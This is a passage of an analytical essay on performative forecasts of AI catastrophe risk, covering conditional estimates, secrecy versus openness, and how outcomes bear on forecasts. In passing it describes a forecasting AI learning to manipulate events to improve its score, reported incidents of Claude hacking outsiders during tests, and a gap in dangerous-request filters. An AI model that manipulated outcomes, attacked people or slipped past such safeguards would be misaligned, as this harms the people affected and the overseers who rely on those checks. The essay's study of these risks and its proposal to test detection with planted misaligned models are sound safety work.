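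- Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest estimating how unpredictable the event was and removing that part from the score. The forecaster then gains nothing by making the event easier. Their method needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, which rules out extinction.
- Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the usual model and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.
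- Prediction markets do better if every trader is small. A trader who can't move the price takes the risk as given and bets until the price matches it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a market ends up close to a self-consistent estimate, but nothing ensures that it ends up at the least harmful one.

A forecaster whose reputation depends on her Brier score has the same incentive to manipulate events as one who is paid for accuracy. Most such forecasters probably don't act on it, since one person's estimate rarely affects an event enough to make manipulation worthwhile. An AI system that gave forecasts to millions of people could have much more influence, and training it to minimise its scoring penalty might unintentionally teach it to use that influence.

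### When nobody knows how readers will react

The main objection to all this is that nobody knows g for AI companies and governments. Grunberg and Modigliani's answer was that anyone who could make a perfect private forecast must already understand how people form expectations and act on them, and so could also work out how people would react to a public forecast. They assumed that a perfect private forecast was possible, but nobody can make one for AI risk. Nor can any forecaster write down a response function that includes an invention nobody has thought of, like the one in Harel's asteroid example.

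So it is unrealistic to expect an exact self-consistent estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, but a forecaster can still narrow the range by putting limits on the slope. Suppose she judges that publishing 12% would result in a risk of 10%. If she knows only that the slope is between −0.9 and 0.9, the self-consistent estimate could be anywhere from 0% to 10.9%. If she can narrow the slope to between −0.2 and 0.2, the estimate must be between 9.5% and 10.3%.

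To estimate the slope, researchers could give many executives or officials the same briefing and vary only the probability in it. They would then multiply the change in conduct by the effect of that conduct on the risk. Suppose that raising the figure from 5% to 15% makes a developer ten points more likely to delay a model, and that a delay lowers the risk by two points. The risk then falls by 0.2 points for a ten-point rise in the estimate, so the slope is only −0.02. At that slope, the forecaster's influence hardly changes which figure is correct, and it matters far less than the disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters.

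The slope for governments may well be small, since American officials cited no probabilities when they acted on AI in 2026. Publishing may still have had an effect, because the slope measures only what happens when the number changes, and a warning might have the same effect whatever number comes with it. Suppose the risk is 12% if nobody publishes an estimate and 10% if someone publishes any figure. Then g is flat and 10% is self-consistent, even though publishing has cut the risk by a sixth.

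Even if the average slope of g is small, g may jump at some point, so researchers should also test figures on both sides of any likely threshold. Round numbers may be thresholds, since readers may react differently to 9% and "double digits". Game theory suggests others, such as the 10% threshold in one version of the stag hunt. If a figure above 10% made both sides stop, g would drop suddenly there, and perhaps no estimate near 10% would be correct. If the same figure instead convinced both sides that the prize was worth racing for, g would rise suddenly, and two estimates with very different consequences might both be correct.

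Fybish and Susnjak offer a cruder method for cases where nobody can measure g. They rate how strongly a prediction influences what it predicts and how serious the effects would be, then use a matrix of the two ratings to decide how much human or technical intervention is needed. Most individual estimates of AI risk probably have a weak influence on an extremely serious outcome. A forecaster making such an estimate might reasonably ignore its influence when she calculates the number, but still ask someone to check how readers are likely to take it.

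A forecaster can give a separate probability of the event for each possible response to her estimate, so that she doesn't have to guess which response it will provoke. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct set of such probabilities exists if the forecast affects the event only through the response.

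## Conditional estimates, withholding and judging forecasts afterwards

A *conditional estimate* is the probability of a harm on the assumption that people follow a stated policy. A forecaster who publishes a single overall figure instead has already judged which policy people will choose, usually without showing it. The overall figure is an average of the conditional estimates, with each weighted by the chance of its policy:

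overall risk = sum of (chance of each policy × risk under that policy).

In the table, which uses invented numbers, the last three columns give the chance of each policy.

| Policy | Risk under it | If she publishes nothing | If publication leads to precautions | If publication feeds a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 20% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Each developer adds its own safeguards | 10% | 40% | 50% | 25% |
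| Governments enforce pacing | 4% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Overall risk | | 14.4% | 11.8% | 16.7% |

If she publishes 14.4%, she will be wrong whichever way readers react. She can be right in both cases by publishing the 20%, 10% and 4% instead, and she then doesn't need to look for a self-consistent overall estimate.

An overall figure can also hide how much of the risk people could change. Two forecasters may both put the risk at 10%. One thinks it is 10% whatever anyone does, while the other thinks it is 19% if developers race and 1% if they don't, and that they are as likely to race as not.

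Sarma and colleagues argue in their RAND report that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any particular action would change that chance. They think this is one reason decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts, and they recommend asking how the forecast changes under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. The advice seems sensible, but they base it on experience, and nobody appears to have tested whether officials pay more attention to conditional forecasts of AI risk.

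### Dice and bullets

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei argued that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He objected to treating the risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and wrote that people could make the risks very small with the right choices.

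This is a good argument for conditional estimates, though Amodei doesn't give any. He doesn't put a number on "very small" or specify the choices it depends on, and his best-known estimate, a 25% chance that things go really badly, is the kind of overall number his argument counts against. He also writes mostly about choices that developers can make. Any one developer can influence its rivals only a little, so from its position their conduct is largely a matter of chance. Amodei's answer is that a leading company can get the others to follow its example.

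In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten, and the chance of one from any cause at one in six. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. These figures assumed that people would come to take the risks seriously and make substantial efforts to reduce them. Under business as usual, his estimates would have been much higher. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expected people to remove in time.

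Two bullets in six chambers is a risk of one in three, so a reader who quotes one in six as the risk if nobody does anything halves Ord's estimate of that risk. Another reader might subtract the benefit of future precautions from one in six, which already includes it, and so count it twice. Ord's figure would also be the same whether people were certain to remove one bullet or had an even chance of removing both or neither.

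### Precedents from banking, climate and the pandemic

Central banks have published conditional forecasts for decades. The Bank of England forecasts growth and inflation on the assumption that its interest rate will follow the path financial markets expect, and it has also published forecasts that assume the rate stays where it is. In November 2022, when the Bank had just raised the rate to 3%, markets expected it to peak at about 5.25%. On that path, the Bank forecast a recession of about two years, with inflation ending up well below its 2% target. It forecast a shorter and shallower recession if the rate stayed at 3%.

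The Bank used the forecast partly to stop its own assumption from coming true. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, said rates would probably have to rise by less than investors expected. Many headlines announced the longest recession on record and left out the assumption.

The rate did reach 5.25%, in August 2023, so the forecast could be checked. Britain had only a short, mild recession, and inflation never fell far below the target. But gas had also become much cheaper since the Bank made its forecast, so it's hard to say how much of the error came from misjudging the effect of interest rates. Even a forecast with one stated condition depends on many others. A central bank at least controls the interest rate, whereas someone forecasting AI risk has to make assumptions about companies and governments she doesn't control.

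Climate scientists faced a problem more like hers, because nobody controls the world's emissions. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says they estimated warming under four "pathways" for greenhouse gases up to 2100. Many of the direst predictions assumed the highest pathway. The world is now heading for somewhere between the two lowest, which Ord attributes partly to human action. The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in 2020 that people had been calling the highest pathway "business as usual", although it had never been the most likely outcome. If they are right, some of the apparent progress came from an exaggerated baseline.

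The closest precedent for an AI warning comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public responded, a scenario they called unlikely. They estimated that isolating the sick and shielding the old would roughly halve that number, and that distancing by the whole population would limit deaths to tens of thousands or fewer.

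Britain locked down a week later. On 25 March Ferguson told members of Parliament that deaths would probably stay below 20,000. Some commentators reported that he had slashed his estimate from 500,000, as if he had admitted a mistake, and he had to explain that he had changed the assumption, not the model. Critics accused him of exaggerating because of the 500,000 estimate, although Britain never met the condition it depended on. The estimate of 20,000, which assumed the measures Britain did take, was too low by half, since about 40,000 people had died by the end of June.

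In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021), Philippe van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that the Imperial model may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour, which makes the model harder to judge as a prediction. They suggest that such a model can also succeed by changing the course of the epidemic for the better. This can't be the only standard, though, because an alarming model with badly wrong figures could also meet it.

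### Problems with conditions

Nobody can check a conditional estimate directly if its condition is never met, but researchers can sometimes check the assumptions behind it. Ferguson's team assumed that about 0.9% of infected people would die and that each infected person would infect 2.4 others on average. Later research on Britain's first wave found a similar death rate and somewhat faster spread, which suggests that the worst-case estimate was not wildly exaggerated for a population that did nothing.

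AI forecasters can likewise publish the steps in their reasoning, some of which people could check long before any catastrophe. For example, someone who gives a 20% risk under racing may be assuming that AI will soon do most AI research. Sarma and colleagues propose rethinking a plan when such signs appear, for example when AI automates more than half of AI research or completes software projects lasting several weeks without help.

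A more subtle problem arises when people adopt a policy because they are already in danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident in the next two years, and governments will pause AI development only if it happens. The risk of a later catastrophe is as follows:

| | With a pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| After an accident | 20% | 40% |
| No accident | 2.5% | 5% |

A pause halves the risk in both rows. But governments pause only after an accident, so catastrophe follows 20% of the pauses and 5% of the cases without a pause. A forecaster who correctly reported these two conditional probabilities would make pausing look four times as dangerous as carrying on. Instead, she needs to estimate what would happen if governments paused now, for reasons unrelated to any new danger. Prediction market prices can mislead in the same way, because the markets can pay out only on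 policies that somebody adopts.

Readers may also react to the conditional figures, because a phrase like "enforced pacing" covers many different responses. Suppose the forecaster publishes a 4% risk under enforced pacing. Regulators find this reassuring and cut back their inspections, and the risk under pacing rises to 7%. She could give separate figures for pacing with and without inspections, but she can't keep dividing the policies indefinitely, since even five developers with three options each make 243 combinations.

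A correct estimate can also discourage people. If a developer learns that pausing alone would lower the risk only from 20% to 19%, it has less reason to pause. Publishing the 4% estimate for enforced pacing alongside it would at least show what an agreement could achieve.

### Publish, brief a few people or withhold

Publishing is also a choice, so a forecaster can estimate the risk if she publishes and the risk if she withholds her estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 12% if she withholds it. If she publishes, readers will respond mainly to the danger or mainly to the rewards of having such powerful AI. The last three columns give the expected risk if she publishes and the chance that readers respond mainly to the danger is 10%, 30% or 60%.

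| Choice | They respond to the danger | They respond to the prize | 10% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish one figure | 9% | 15% | 14.4% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| Publish conditionally | 8% | 14% | 13.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Brief a few people | 11% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 11.8% | 11.5% |
| Withhold | 12% | 12% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

With these numbers, she should withhold the estimate if the chance is below about 17%, brief a few people if it is between 17% and 37.5%, and publish conditionally if it is higher. Briefing a few people can neither help nor harm as much as publication. Conditional publication is better than publishing one figure here only because the table is based on the assumption that readers who see which policies work are more likely to adopt them. If newspapers drop the conditions and print the highest number, that advantage disappears.

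#### Secrecy

Nuclear physics provides an early test of secrecy. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing their results on fission, but a French team led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused. In 1940 he persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, rejected it and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

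Fermi's measurement was a technical fact that a rival needed and failed to find. A probability of catastrophe on its own seldom helps a rival as much, so the argument for secrecy applies much more to the evidence behind an estimate, which is more dangerous to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In November 2026, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers".

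METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that something important is missing. But Anthropic decided what would help its rivals, and companies can have other reasons to hide evidence, such as fear of regulators. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outsiders can't examine.

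Secrecy is also hard to keep when many people know the same thing. Suppose ten forecasters independently reach an estimate that would do harm if published, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*, and they advise people in this position to defer to the judgment of the group, though a group with a shared interest in silence may also be wrong.

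#### Openness

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. She thinks that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague for anyone to verify, and that shared safety standards will be impossible until much more evidence is public. She gives three arguments:

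- Companies need to know in detail how their competitors handle safety, and law and rivalry make it hard to tell each other privately. Researchers at AI companies already read other companies' risk reports for this purpose.
- Scientists outside the companies would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from speed than the companies' employees do. If they could examine the evidence, they would probably favour a different balance between safety and speed.
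- Outsiders who can see an evaluator's evidence can judge whether the evaluator is any good, which makes it harder for companies to hire friendly ones.

The main objection to the first argument is that competitors would also read anything useful for building better models, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Cotra's case is stronger for evidence about monitoring or training safeguards, because the public gains if rivals copy them. Her point about outside scientists is reasonable, but their different incentives don't make them neutral, and people who expect to gain little from AI may underweight its benefits. As for judging evaluators, a company with the right to redact can remove the evidence that one was too lenient.

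Cotra accepts that complete transparency is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it had used.

#### Private briefings

Briefing a few people avoids some of these problems, since a company can show an evaluator things it would not publish. Private review can also come before publication instead of replacing it. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) says it had seen an unredacted version from February, received another in March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the March one.

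Private warnings aren't necessarily safer than public ones. Einstein's private letter to Roosevelt helped start a bomb project that nobody outside the government could criticise. A forecaster who briefs only officials should ask what those officials want, because no one else will be there to object if they respond by pursuing the technology for the advantage it offers.

### What an outcome proves

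People usually judge a forecast by what happened. For a one-off event such as the arrival of AGI, they have little else to judge it by, because nobody has a track record of predicting it. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had failed. Skill at short-term questions about AI may not carry over to predicting AGI.

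Ord distinguishes two reasons a forecast of disaster can fail to come true. People may have lowered the risk, or they may have discovered that it was always lower than they thought. Both happened with climate change. Lower emissions reduced the expected warming. Separately, scientists narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which lowered the estimated chance of very bad outcomes without anyone having changed the climate. The new range counts against someone who had expected 5°C from a doubling, but lower emissions don't, because her forecast was about what a doubling would do. The two reasons are easy to tell apart here because climate scientists published conditional forecasts.

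#### Kopec's voters

Publication can also change how strongly a successful prediction supports the theory behind it. Kopec shows this with an election in which A, B and C will each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst theorises that A will vote for X, so she predicts that X will win. If she doesn't publish her prediction, X wins 75% of the time when her theory is true and 25% of the time when it is false. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a *likelihood ratio* of 3. A ratio above 1 means X's victory supports the theory, a ratio below 1 means it counts against the theory, and a ratio of 1 means it is no evidence either way.

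If the analyst announces her prediction, the ratio depends on how the voters react. The last column shows how confident she should be in her theory after X wins, if she began at 50%.

| Effect of the announcement | X wins if the theory is true | X wins if it is false | Ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 75% | 25% | 3 | 75% |
| B votes for X whatever happens | 100% | 50% | 2 | 67% |
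| B and C vote for X only if A chooses Y | 75% | 100% | 0.75 | 43% |
| B and C vote for X only if A does | 100% | 25% | 4 | 80% |
| X is certain to win | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

In the third row, the analyst should trust her theory less than before, even though her prediction comes true. The last row is like Merton's bank. If the rumour is sure to cause a run, the bank's failure is no evidence about whether the bank was sound.

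In *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias* (2022), Timotej Cejka agrees that publishing a forecast can change what an observation proves, but regards this as an ordinary bias that standard econometric methods can in principle remove, not a deep problem for social science. For example, a researcher could measure the effect of announcing a forecast by announcing it in some randomly chosen towns and not in others.

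Kopec's table partly supports this reply, because an analyst who knows how the voters react can work out the right ratio. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often anyone knows how they react. Researchers can find out if they have enough towns to compare, but they have no comparison group for one world and one possible extinction. Cejka's argument therefore depends heavily on the qualifier "in principle".

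The Year 2000 computer bug falls between these extremes. Experts warned that old software would fail when the date changed, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. The economist John Quiggin later pointed out that countries that had done little had hardly more trouble than those that had done a lot, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. But the comparison is imperfect, because the countries that had done little also used software that other people had already fixed.

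#### A warning, precautions and no disaster

Suppose people warn of an AI catastrophe, developers take precautions, and nothing happens. Those who gave the warning say the precautions worked, and sceptics say there was never any danger. Assume the risk without precautions was 30% if the warning was right and 1% if the sceptics are right, and that precautions cut it by 90%.

| | No disaster if the warners are right | No disaster if the sceptics are right | Ratio |
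|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 70% | 99% | 0.71 |
| Precautions | 97% | 99.9% | 0.97 |

When no disaster happens, someone who began with 50% confidence in the warners should drop to 41% if developers took no precautions, but only to 49% if they did. So when precautions follow a warning, the absence of disaster is almost no evidence about whether the warners were right. It also doesn't show that the precautions worked, because both sides expected a good outcome.

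Kopec's strangest case can also arise. Suppose a warning makes developers search for a particular fault. If the fault exists, they find it and are so alarmed that they rebuild everything, which leaves a 0.1% risk of disaster. If it doesn't exist, they relax and leave other faults in place, and the risk is 1%. Disaster is then ten times as likely if the warning is false.

What people find while taking precautions is usually better evidence for judging a forecast than the final outcome. The 18,000 security problems that Anthropic's staff found during its training delay support warnings about the company's security, whether or not anyone would have exploited them, but they are much weaker evidence about its models' goals.

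Even an actual incident needs interpretation. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, has pointed out that the company told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders resulted from a misconfiguration and weren't evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, according to a summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A badly configured test can explain how Claude could reach other people's computers, but not why it attacked them, unless it thought they were part of the test.

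### METR's review of a low estimate

In an August 2026 report on the risks from its own models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary adds that Anthropic had also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after discovering an eleven-month gap in the automated filters meant to block dangerous requests. The earlier rating was too optimistic even if no attacker ever used the gap, and eleven uneventful months had not revealed this.

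Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment risk on several separate claims: the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably, or at least possibly, prevent a catastrophe if a model did have dangerous tendencies.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't sure that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

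Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly brief review entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed the review. A veto matters to readers because a company might let favourable reviews through and stop the rest. The reviewers report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their criticism of Anthropic's methods makes this easier to believe.

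No catastrophe followed, but that is very weak evidence for Anthropic's methods. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over six months was 0.1% if Anthropic was right about its models and 5% if it was wrong. Six months without a catastrophe would then give a likelihood ratio of 1.05, enough to raise someone's confidence that Anthropic was right from 50% to 51%. The lack of a catastrophe could also mean that the models were too weak to do serious harm, rather than well behaved.

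That difference matters for later models. If the risk was low because the July models were limited, METR's agreement is in effect a conditional estimate, and the condition will stop holding as models improve, perhaps soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

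Testing the methods would provide much better evidence than waiting. Evaluators could secretly train some models to have dangerous goals and see how many of these models Anthropic's staff detect. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and the staff find nothing wrong with it. If their methods catch 95% of the planted cases and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If they catch only half, it falls to about 5%. Accidental misalignment may be harder to find than planted misalignment, so the true chance could be higher in either case.
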